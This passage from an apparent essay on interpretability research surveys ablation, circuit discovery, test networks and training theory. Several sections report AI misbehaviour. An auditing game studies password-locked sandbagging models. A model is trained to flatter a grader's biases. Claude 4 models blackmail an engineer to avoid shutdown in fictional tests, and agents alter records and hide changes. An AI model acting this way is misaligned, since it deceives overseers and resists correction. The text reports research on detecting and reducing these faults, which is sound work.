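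The two neuroscientists also asked for a test of whether the model's workspace had a threshold similar to one seen in people, for whom a faint image either enters awareness or doesn't, with little in between. Gurnee's group then blended the input codes for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations followed the blend smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled close to one country or the other, as predicted from a theory about brains.

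The two workspaces may still be built differently. The theory predicts that the brain uses specialised neurons with long connections and keeps information active through feedback loops. The model's workspace is spread over ordinary units, and information passes through the layers in one direction.

Neel Nanda, another commentator, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company. He distinguishes methods that find a network's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the lens in the first group. For example, when Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. This gives the order of the steps but not how the model gets 21 from 4 and 17. An attribution graph might show that, as one did for 36 + 59.

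### When silencing a part changes nothing

An animal sometimes seems healthy after geneticists delete one of its genes, because a related gene makes up for the loss. Trained networks can compensate in a similar way. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end. When they switched off these heads, others that had contributed little took over much of the copying.

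Even without such backups, a network may reach the same answer by several routes. In the question about Dallas, the graph showed direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the path through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied. They note that biologists often find direct and indirect routes side by side in living cells too.

Silencing one part at a time can therefore miss parts that matter, as it did with the cells in the corner of Thompson's evolved circuit. Silencing parts in pairs could reveal some of them, but 30 million features make about 450 trillion pairs. Attribution graphs help because they show what each route contributes while the network is intact, but they can't show a backup that becomes active only after damage.

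The size of a contribution can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to indulge the supposed biases of an automatic grader, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model said chocolate. In the graph, the features representing the grader's biases had only a weak influence on this answer, and most of the support for "chocolate" came through other paths. Yet suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak influence can decide the outcome when the alternatives are close, so researchers need both the graph and the experiment.

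### The same patient twice

Ablation and stimulation are better tools for studying networks than for studying animals, because researchers can run the same network on the same words with and without a change. Any difference in the word scores must then come from the change. A biologist who removes an organ can't find out what that animal would have done at that moment with the organ in place, so she compares groups of animals and hopes that the other differences between them average out.

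Biology's comparative method is harder to apply to networks. Biologists can learn about a human bone from a bat's wing because both species inherited the limb from a common ancestor, but two networks trained separately from random starting weights have no common ancestor. If both contain a workspace, as Claude and Qwen seem to, it may be because they learned from similar text with similar architectures. Finding a workspace in both makes the result more general, but researchers can't assume that other details will match, since networks can learn different methods of addition, such as the clock and pizza methods. A chat model does, in a sense, descend from its base model, so comparing the two can narrow down when a behaviour appeared, although explaining how it developed takes a record of training.

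### Lazebnik's radio

Some biologists have doubted that these methods work well even in biology. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik, who studied cell death, imagined his colleagues trying to repair a broken transistor radio. They buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory concludes that the long metal aerial is the most important part. Another finds that the radio can play without it but needs a different part. They argue until somebody discovers the switch between FM and AM, which use different aerials. Even then, the broken radio may not work, because its parts may all be present but badly tuned.

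An engineer would use a circuit diagram, which shows how the parts are connected and gives a value for each. Lazebnik concluded that biologists needed a formal language of this kind, one precise enough to support calculations. (Neuroscientists later put the same worry to the test on a real device, the 6502 chip.)

Philosophers of biology have questioned how far such comparisons with machines can go. Maarten Boudry and Massimo Pigliucci argued in 2013 that organisms are much messier than anything an engineer would build, and that talk of genetic "blueprints" and "programs" makes them sound easier to take apart and redesign than they are. Sara Green was more sympathetic to reverse engineering in a 2015 paper. She agreed that one part of an organism may serve many functions, that many parts may serve the same function, and that these relations change over time. But she thought biologists could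 still look for general principles of organisation without expecting each part to have only one job.

A trained network is somewhere between the radio and the cell. Its exact wiring is available, as Lazebnik wanted, and its weights usually stay fixed while people use it, which mostly removes one of Green's difficulties. But the relation between its parts and functions is as tangled as the philosophers say it is in organisms. Lazebnik's point about tuning applies especially well, because a network's behaviour depends on the values of billions of weights, and it can go wrong with no part missing or broken. An attribution graph partly provides the language he asked for, since every arrow has a number and leads to predictions that an experiment can test, although the labels and groupings still depend on a person's judgement.

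### From one answer to a safe system

Biological methods can explain the mechanism behind particular answers and give some control. The harm pressure study did both. The methods are less consistent at prediction, as the unexpected 91 showed, and an account of one prompt may not apply to another.

These methods offer little assurance that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only modest evidence of its safety, because they could easily have missed the problem. Examining the workspace could also miss problems. Gurnee and colleagues warn that if training reinforced a harmful behaviour until it became automatic, the model might carry it out without using the workspace, just as Claude went on writing in Spanish.

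## How can a method be checked when nobody knows the right answer?

The Chipworks team could check its account of the encryption chip by comparing the simulation's outputs with the real chip's and by looking up the DES standard. A researcher who explains part of a trained network can also compare outputs, but she has no standard to look up. Suppose she concludes that a group of neurons works out which of two dates is earlier. Her explanation could be short and fit her examples, and silencing the group could cause mistakes with dates, even if the neurons actually compare numbers of any kind.

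Neuroscientists have the same problem. Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes it as circular, because they cannot test a method of analysis without the right data and cannot tell whether data are useful without a tested method. One way out is to try the method on a system whose workings are already known.

### Neuroscience on a games console

Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the simulated 6502 chip that the Visual6502 team had built from its netlist. They treated the chip as a brain and three Atari games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. The simulation ran more than a thousand times slower than the real chip, so nobody played the games. The researchers recorded ten seconds of each game as it started up.

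They began with lesions. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more transistor than the chip has.) Every transistor on the chip belongs to a circuit that does a simple job any game can use, such as adding, so it would be wrong to call some of the 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

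The NAND gate from the section on chips shows how such a result can arise. Its output Q is 0 only when inputs A and B are both 1. If the transistor controlled by A is stuck on, Q is the opposite of B, which is wrong only when A is 0 and B is 1. A game that never relies on that combination while starting up will start normally. The effect of the lesion therefore depends as much on the game's program as on the gate.

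Jonas and Kording next tried tuning curves, which neuroscientists use to find out what a neuron responds to. They counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The researchers knew from the chip's design that the five they singled out had no direct role in setting brightness. They suggested that the switching rate and the brightness probably both varied with the stage of the game.

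Analyzing the wiring gave better results. A program sorted the transistors around three registers into groups by their connections. One group held stored values, others mostly inverted signals, and another controlled access to a shared set of wires. Jonas and Kording were unimpressed, since the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the groups did not explain how the chip computes. That seems a little harsh, because a chip analyst would find such groups a useful start.

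They also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped predict activity in another, a common way of guessing which brain regions influence which. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

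Finally, they tried dimensionality reduction, which describes many signals as mixtures of a few. They approximated the activity of all 3,510 transistors with mixtures of six signals, then compared the six with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are real, but they leave out most of what a computer engineering student learns. None of the analyses revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then turns on the parts that carry it out.

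### Is a processor a fair test?

Jonas and Kording concede that a processor is a poor model of a brain. Brains are analogue and do far more things at once, a typical neuron has thousands of times more inputs than a transistor, and evolution works very differently from a small team of engineers. But they argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has no randomness, its parts are all of one type, and the researchers could record or change any of them. If a method fails on the chip, they see little reason to trust it on a brain.

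The comparison with a trained network has another weakness. A game is a program stored in a cartridge, and the 6502 runs whatever program it is given. In Olah's analogy, a network's weights are the program and its architecture is the processor. Silencing a neuron therefore removes part of the program, whereas forcing a transistor on damages the machine that runs it. We might reasonably expect to find a method of addition in a network's weights, even though we would not expect to find *Donkey Kong* in the processor.

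Jonas and Kording also say that lesions would mean more if the chip repeated one operation while they made them, and that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. The study of how Claude adds 36 and 59 had both advantages. The 6502 study is thus a strong reason for caution about damaging parts and watching a broad behaviour such as "playing a game", but a weaker one for caution about experiments on a single narrow calculation.

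### Networks with a known program inside

A network whose program somebody wrote is a closer stand-in for a trained network. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. They compare the usual way of developing interpretability tools to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar shape.

One of their programs reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it computes:

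| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

In the compiled network, a block of neurons computes the second row, and an attention head then averages that row over the positions so far. The network has four layers because attention and neuron blocks must alternate. The first and last layers do nothing, so a tool that assigns either of them an important role is wrong.

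Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each quantity has its own place in the activations. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing their activations into fewer numbers. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained only the conversion between the full and the compressed activations. The letter-counting network used 14 numbers at each position, but six were enough.

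After compression, a network for sorting numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its activations no longer closely matched the original's. The original marked each number's place in the sorted order with a 1 in a row of 0s, so the third of five places was 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The compressed version seemed to store the place as a single quantity. Even this limited training had changed the method, so the researchers no longer had an exact answer to check a tool against. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a tool.

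In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found a way to train networks that have more natural weights but still follow a known program. Suppose the program adds a and b, then multiplies the sum by c. The researchers choose a part of the network to hold the sum. During training, they run the network on 2, 3 and 4, where the sum is 5 and the answer is 20, but replace that part's activations with those from a run on 1, 1 and 9, where the sum is 2. The program would now compute 2 × 4, so they train the network to answer 8. They also replace activations in parts with no assigned job and train the network to still answer 20, which stops it from using those parts to compute the answer.

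They made 86 such networks and used 16 of them to compare methods that search automatically for circuits. One method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output. It clearly beat a rival method, though an earlier study had struggled to tell which of the two was better. A faster method, which estimates the effect of each removal from gradients, did poorly, but a refined version called EAP-IG performed similarly to ACDC.

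Comparisons of this kind can show that a popular method is bad, but they are less useful for showing that a method is good. Each test network does only one small task, and Gupta and colleagues trained it to contain one tidy circuit, which an ordinary network may not have.

Researchers still use compiled programs, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 121 that GPT-4 wrote. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) proposes compiling many programs into transformer weights and training another network to translate the weights back into code. Such a decompiler would first learn patterns specific to the compiler, which may not appear in networks trained by gradient descent.

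### Looking for something in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals correlated with the photographs. The mistake was running many tests without correcting for their number. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests on noise will give about 50 false positives.

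Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to find. If the analysis gives an equally good result on that copy, the original result is not evidence of a mechanism produced by training.

They applied this control to probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a network's activations. One probe had to tell from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, whether a film review was favourable. It beat random guessing at every layer. The researchers then gave BERT new random weights 100 times, and trained a probe on each version. If k of the B random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

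p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1)

When no random network does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. When 12 do, p is 13/101, or about 0.13, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05.

None of BERT's layers passed this test for film reviews, although the later layers seemed to be starting to do better than the random network. A random network can do well because its arithmetic scrambles the words without erasing them. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" still produce different activations, and the probe can learn which is which. The high score came from the reviews and the probe, and the test could detect little contribution from BERT's training.

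BERT's middle layers did beat the random networks at naming each word's part of speech, though by much less than they beat guessing. In a different model, Pythia-160m, Méloux and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names. The codes the model uses for its input tokens already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers had therefore added some knowledge of geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

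This control is easy to run, and researchers can narrow it, for example by randomizing a single block of layers to test whether that block matters. But beating a random network is an easy test to pass. It shows that training produced something the method detects, which a researcher may still describe wrongly. A probe can also detect information that the rest of the network never uses.

### Searching for a planted secret

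So far, the people running the test have known the answer. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another team has to find it without being told what it is. This tests the investigators' judgement as well as their tools.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead developers to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The referee could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there. The other three models were harmless, though the red team could give them odd habits. An earlier game, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues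 in 2025, had no harmless models designed to raise false alarms.

The blue team had three or four people, the test results, and a weaker model that they knew to be harmless.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Access | Transcripts, prompts and probes of the activations | Training the models as well, on up to 16 worked examples per test |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

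In phase one, the blue team missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Coin tosses would have classified two or three models correctly on average. The probes were more informative than the transcripts and correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms, and the team struggled to tell when to trust them.

Training was the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored both sandbagging models to full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a better score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to measure a model's real ability can use this method without deciding whether the model was sandbagging.

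The result does not give a detection rate, because Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models, counting an easier trial game, and both sandbagging models in the main game started from the same Llama model. The red team also trained the behaviour in directly. A model that began to sandbag without such training might be easier to catch, because it might write down its reasons, or harder, because it might resist investigation. Still, the game is a useful corrective to reported successes, in which researchers usually know what they are looking for and seldom have to identify models that lack the behaviour.

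### When several explanations fit

Even a researcher who can read and change every number in a network may find that two explanations fit the available evidence equally well. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability.

Méloux and colleagues give a small example in which the input X is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is "A or B", which is 1 if either part is 1. To test whether a set of parts explains the output, a researcher sets all the other parts to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. A alone passes, and so does B alone. Choosing the smallest set doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size and have the same role in the network.

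The researcher can learn more by forcing a part to a value it would not normally take. The table shows the whole network's output and the output each explanation predicts.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both parts gets every column right. Real networks contain similar duplication, such as the backup attention heads in GPT-2. In a network of that size, nobody knows in advance which experiments would distinguish between rival explanations. Searches through every possible explanation of some toy networks found many that fitted the evidence but contradicted one another.

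*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that EAP-IG, which did well on Gupta and colleagues' networks, can find markedly different circuits when researchers reword the prompts that define the behaviour. The paper develops a way to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the set of examples. This would remove one source of arbitrary results, but a stable circuit could still be only one of several that fit, as it would be if a method always chose A.

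Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that survive, for example "either A or B is enough", instead of whichever one the software happened to return. This advice suits both researchers who believe that a network implements one true algorithm and those who judge an explanation only by its usefulness. The first group needs evidence that rules out rival explanations. An engineer who removes A to stop a behaviour needs to know that B can still produce it.

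### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Finding the smallest working circuit in a large network by trying every set of neurons would also take too much computing. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible sets, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about a billion billion for 60.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many such searches almost certainly have no fast method that always works. It studies plain layered networks, which also form the neuron blocks of transformers. One problem it covers is finding a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on one input. This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but a fast method that always found one would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody has been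 able to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Finding a circuit that works on every possible input is harder still, because even checking one proposed circuit may mean searching through all the inputs. This helps explain why circuits that look right on a set of test prompts often fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues proved that even finding a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest is hard. The problem remains hard even when the number of layers is limited.

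Some more modest questions have fast answers:

- Which neurons are active on every text in one list and inactive on every text in another? One pass through the texts is enough, so it is easy to find candidates for a date neuron.
- Which circuit works on a given input and contains at least one neuron that it can't do without? A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that remained just before the last removal form such a circuit. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 tests.
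- Does a behaviour survive the removal of any combination of parts from a short list? Ten parts have only 1,024 combinations.

The circuit in the second case may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which also removes one connection at a time, is well suited to finding circuits like this but unlikely to find the smallest ones. That would explain some of the mixed results people get with ACDC.

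These proofs show that no fast method can be expected to succeed on every network, including ones built to be as hard as possible, but the networks people actually train may be easier. Proving that two digital circuits behave identically is also hard in the worst case, yet Tang and colleagues did it for all 30 circuits in their contest, because engineers have built software that works well on the cases that arise in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that some searches for circuits in neural networks could be translated into a form that such software accepts.

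They doubt that trained networks are easy, because current methods disagree so often. But their theorems don't settle the question, and how developers train a network can affect the answer, as it did with OpenAI's weight-sparse models.

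## Does knowing how a network was trained explain what it became?

The process that made a trained network may be easier to understand than the network itself. Konrad Kording had tried the methods of neuroscience on the 6502 chip two years before he and Lillicrap recommended studying that process in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand such code in an ordinary course. The finished network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

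Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People understand a system when they have a description of it that is short enough to communicate and that helps them to change the system or build variants.
2. A network that does well at a complicated task has no such description, because most of what it has learned comes from a world that is itself too complicated to summarise.
3. The network's architecture, objective and learning rule do have one.
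4. So, for now, people who want to understand networks should study how they learn.

They support the claim about complicated tasks by comparing two games. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at noughts and crosses, although 255,168 different games are possible. A long game of Go might have 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices at each, which makes 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games. Advice that ruled out 99.9 per cent of them would still leave 10¹⁵⁹⁷. Much everyday knowledge is also hard to condense. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but they couldn't work out these facts from a general principle.

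But incompressible knowledge can still be organised simply. It is easy to explain how to look up a number in a telephone directory, even though the directory can't be shortened much without losing numbers. A network that has learned a million facts might retrieve them all by one method or by a million unrelated ones, and only a study of the finished network could show which.

Lillicrap and Kording also set a high standard, since they thought a useful account of a finished network would let programmers write a powerful one directly, without training it. People can understand something important about a system without being able to build it, as the doctors who first treated diabetes with insulin did with the pancreas.

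### A simple rule with a complicated outcome

It is tempting to conclude that a simple recipe explains its product. Lillicrap and Kording's argument does not require this, and a rule for filling in rows of 0s and 1s, known as Rule 30, shows why it does not follow. Each new digit depends on the digit directly above it and that digit's two neighbours. If the left-hand one of the three is 1, the new digit is 1 only when the other two are both 0. If the left-hand one is 0, the new digit is 1 when at least one of the others is 1. Starting from a single 1 with 0s on both sides, the rule gives:

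```
     1
    111
   11001
  1101111
 110010001
11011110111
```

The middle column continues 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, with no obvious pattern. Someone who knows the rule would still have to work through the rows to find the middle digit of row 1,000.

On the left edge, by contrast, every row from the third on begins with 110, and the fourth digit alternates between 0 and 1 from one row to the next. This follows from the rule, because the three digits above the new fourth digit are 1, 0 and the old fourth digit, and the rule then turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. So knowing how something was produced can explain some of its features exactly and still leave others to be discovered by looking.

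Training is less simple than Rule 30 because it also depends on data, and the 100 lines of code do not include the training photographs. Lillicrap and Kording count the data among the things that nobody can communicate in full, and call only the rest of the recipe simple.

### A physics of training

Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that any description of a brain could be that short and still reproduce what the brain can do. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry effects from early life.

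Simon and colleagues, whose paper gave the four-part definition of a training recipe, find the same example encouraging. They argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, and propose calling it learning mechanics. It would mostly describe averages over many weights and examples, such as how fast the loss falls. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one can predict how quickly a network will improve without knowing how it recognises a cat.

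Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence:

- Researchers can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks often become easier to describe as their size approaches infinity, as gases do.
- Some overall measurements, including the loss, follow simple laws.
- Theorists can work out how to adjust settings such as the learning rate when a network grows.
- Networks with different architectures or data often end up alike in certain ways.

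The smallest case with an exact solution has two weights in a row and no nonlinear function. Its output is w₁w₂x. Let x always be 1, let the correct answer be s, and write p for the product w₁w₂. The loss is (s − p)². If the training steps are very small, the weights change at these rates:

dw₁/dt = 2w₂(s − p) and dw₂/dt = 2w₁(s − p)

Weights that start equal stay equal, and their product then changes at the rate

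dp/dt = 4p(s − p)

Learning is slow while p is close to zero, speeds up, and slows again as p approaches s. If p starts at p₀, its value at time t is

p(t) = s ÷ (1 + (s/p₀ − 1)e^(−4st))

Suppose a network has one such pair of weights for a strong pattern in the data (s = 3) and another for a weak one (s = 1), and all four weights start at 0.1.

| Time | Strong pattern (target 3) | Weak pattern (target 1) |
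|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2.99 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.97 |

The network has almost finished learning the strong pattern when it has learned about a third of the weak one. If it had a single weight for each pattern, starting at zero, it would learn the same fraction of both at every moment. The delay therefore comes from putting one weight after another. Simon and colleagues credit the general solution to a 2014 paper by Saxe and others, and report that ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler things first.

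In this tiny case, the theory even explains the final weights, because the difference between the squares of w₁ and w₂ never changes during training. When s is 3, weights that start at 2 and 0 end at about 2.37 and 1.27, whereas two weights that start at 0.1 both end at about 1.73.

Theory can also help predict whether a network will develop an orderly internal structure. In one experiment, a network with 200 neurons was trained to imitate one with three. When researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and clustered around the three patterns that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly changed, although the loss still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy", a distinction they found by studying infinitely wide networks. Knowing which kind of training a network had is useful to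 anyone looking for meaningful neurons in it.

### Laws that predict the average

The best-known results are scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. In the simplest form, for data,

loss = A × D^(−α)

where D is the amount of data and A and α are constants that researchers measure. With an invented α of 0.1 and a starting loss of 4, ten times as much data would bring the loss down to 3.18, a hundred times to 2.52 and a thousand times to 2.00. Developers can fit such a curve to small networks and use it to forecast the loss of a large one before they pay to train it.

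Simon and colleagues regard predicting α from the data and the architecture as a decisive test for any explanation of scaling laws. Nobody can yet do this reliably, so for now the laws are closer to Kepler's description of planetary motion than to Newton's explanation of it.

Theorists have got further with a law about the learning rate, η. The loss is like a valley, with the current weights as a point on its side. If the valley is a bowl with curvature c, each step multiplies the point's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. With a learning rate of 0.05 and c at 30, the factor is −0.5, so the point crosses to the other side but lands closer to the bottom. With c at 44, the factor is −1.2, and each step takes the point further away. The threshold is c = 2/η, which is 40 here. In real networks that learn from all their data at every step, c typically rises to about this value and then hovers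 there, because the valley is not a perfect bowl and the oscillations push the weights towards flatter ground. Calculations based on this idea closely match the paths the weights take.

Other results let developers find a good learning rate on a small network and, with the right scaling, use it on a much wider one, where trial and error would be expensive.

The evidence that different networks end up alike is more mixed. Image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. The activations of language models and vision models also seem to become more similar as the models improve, but this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. The clock and pizza networks are a counterexample, since they use different methods of addition.

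### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability to be its biology. Researchers in learning mechanics could define "feature" mathematically and work out when networks should have sparse or separable parts. Interpretability researchers would give them findings to explain, such as the circles in the modular adder. The study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would be the psychology of deep learning.

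They also hope that learning mechanics will do for interpretability what evolution does for biology. A theory would have to explain more to fit this comparison than to fit the one with physics. Biologists use evolution to explain why a species has a particular bone, which requires the history of its ancestors as well as general laws. A theory of averages alone would not explain why a particular network has a date neuron.

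Sceptics point out that people have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks are recent, that researchers can now test ideas on them quickly, and that other sciences took decades too. These are good reasons to keep trying, though the solved cases are better evidence that the effort will succeed. Another objection is that the solved networks are far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories already help engineers choose settings, which is a true but modest claim.

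They are less convincing about high-level behaviour. They agree that it matters and propose studying all three levels, with interpretability connecting the physics to the psychology. But they give no example of a calculation that derives a trait such as honesty from a training recipe.

Their answer to people who expect AI to work out the theory first may not last either. They thought AI was unlikely to do this alone and expected human experts to remain involved. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the more practical problem of designing training to reduce known faults such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from the humans' ideas did not improve the agents' results.

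### Fitting the world without a formula

Some scientists doubt that the inner workings of brains or neural networks can be described compactly. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, compare training to evolution, which keeps what works without understanding why it works. They argue that the results reflect a mindless search and the structure of the world, but that people mistake them for elegant designs.

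Suppose some measurements follow a parabola. A scientist who finds the formula can predict points far beyond the measured range. A model with a huge number of adjustable values can closely fit a dense set of measurements and predict new points between them without containing the formula, but it will usually fail outside the measured range. Hasson and colleagues call this approach direct fit, and argue that it works in practice because few situations fall outside the range of a large enough set of examples.

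Their main example is FaceNet, a face recognition network with 140 million weights. It learned from 200 million pictures of 8 million people, and could then tell apart people who were not in those pictures. They argue that the same network would have been worse at recognising East Asian faces if its developers had left such faces out of the training data. This is a useful prediction, and one can make it knowing only the training data.

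But direct fit describes the training process better than it describes the network that training produces. Training fitted the modular adder to its examples in the same mindless way, yet the network learned a compact method based on angles. The idea is also harder to apply to language models. It is fairly clear what makes a face resemble the faces in a collection, but much less clear which moral dilemmas resemble a given set of conversations.

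### Teaching a model not to blackmail

Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it tried to correct its Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional scenarios, the models controlled a company's email and were given information that an engineer was about to shut them down and was having an affair. The models sometimes responded by blackmailing the engineer.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible origins for this behaviour. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded something like it. The behaviour might have been a side effect of training for other abilities. Or the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, might not have covered situations where an AI acts on its own, so the model fell back on its pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

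They favour the last explanation. One of the models misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it no longer connected the character with its safety training. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail, and further training by reward did not bring the misbehaviour back. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, because good stories might help even if bad stories had not done the harm.

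The researchers then compared several sets of extra training examples for Claude Sonnet 4. The last column gives the model's average rate of misbehaviour in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| What the examples showed | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | None | 22 per cent |
| An AI that resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15 per cent |
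| An AI that resists and discusses its values | About 30 million | 3 per cent |
| More examples of an AI that resists and discusses its values | 85 million | 1 per cent |
| An AI that advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1 per cent |

The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of close imitations of the test, with less than a twenty-eighth of the text. This suggests that resemblance to the test was not what mattered, because the advice conversations resembled it least. In them, the AI only talks about someone else's dilemma.

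The advice also carried over better to other situations. Training on imitations of the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, so a developer who relied on the blackmail test alone would have thought the problem was solved. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

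Small details of the training recipe had large effects. To produce the advice, Claude wrote a first answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent. "Train on good advice about dilemmas" describes both recipes, so nobody could have predicted the difference from that description alone.

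### When training does not carry over

Seven months later, Lindsey gave a less hopeful account. Explaining why his team at Anthropic had turned to more immediate safety work, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of examples and reported which ones worked, and some of their own attempts had the fault Lindsey describes. They suggest it helps to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. But they admit they do not fully understand why documents about the constitution teach it better than chats with the same content. They say gaps like this make it harder to predict how their methods will work in new settings.

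Anthropic later explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and found AI agents altering records, hiding a change to a program, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting for them. Low scores on the blackmail tests had not ruled out any of these behaviours.

Developers can gain some control over what a network becomes without a theory of how it will turn out, provided that they have good tests for the faults they care about. Chen and colleagues' AI agents found training methods to counter ten kinds of fault. Working largely by trial and error, each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and tried to improve its scores. The best of these methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in long audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

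General theories of a model's character have the same limit as scaling laws. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, for example, offers an explanation of why modern training tends to produce AIs that behave like people. Even if that explanation is right, it would not predict which person a given model will resemble when someone threatens to shut it down.

### Running history again

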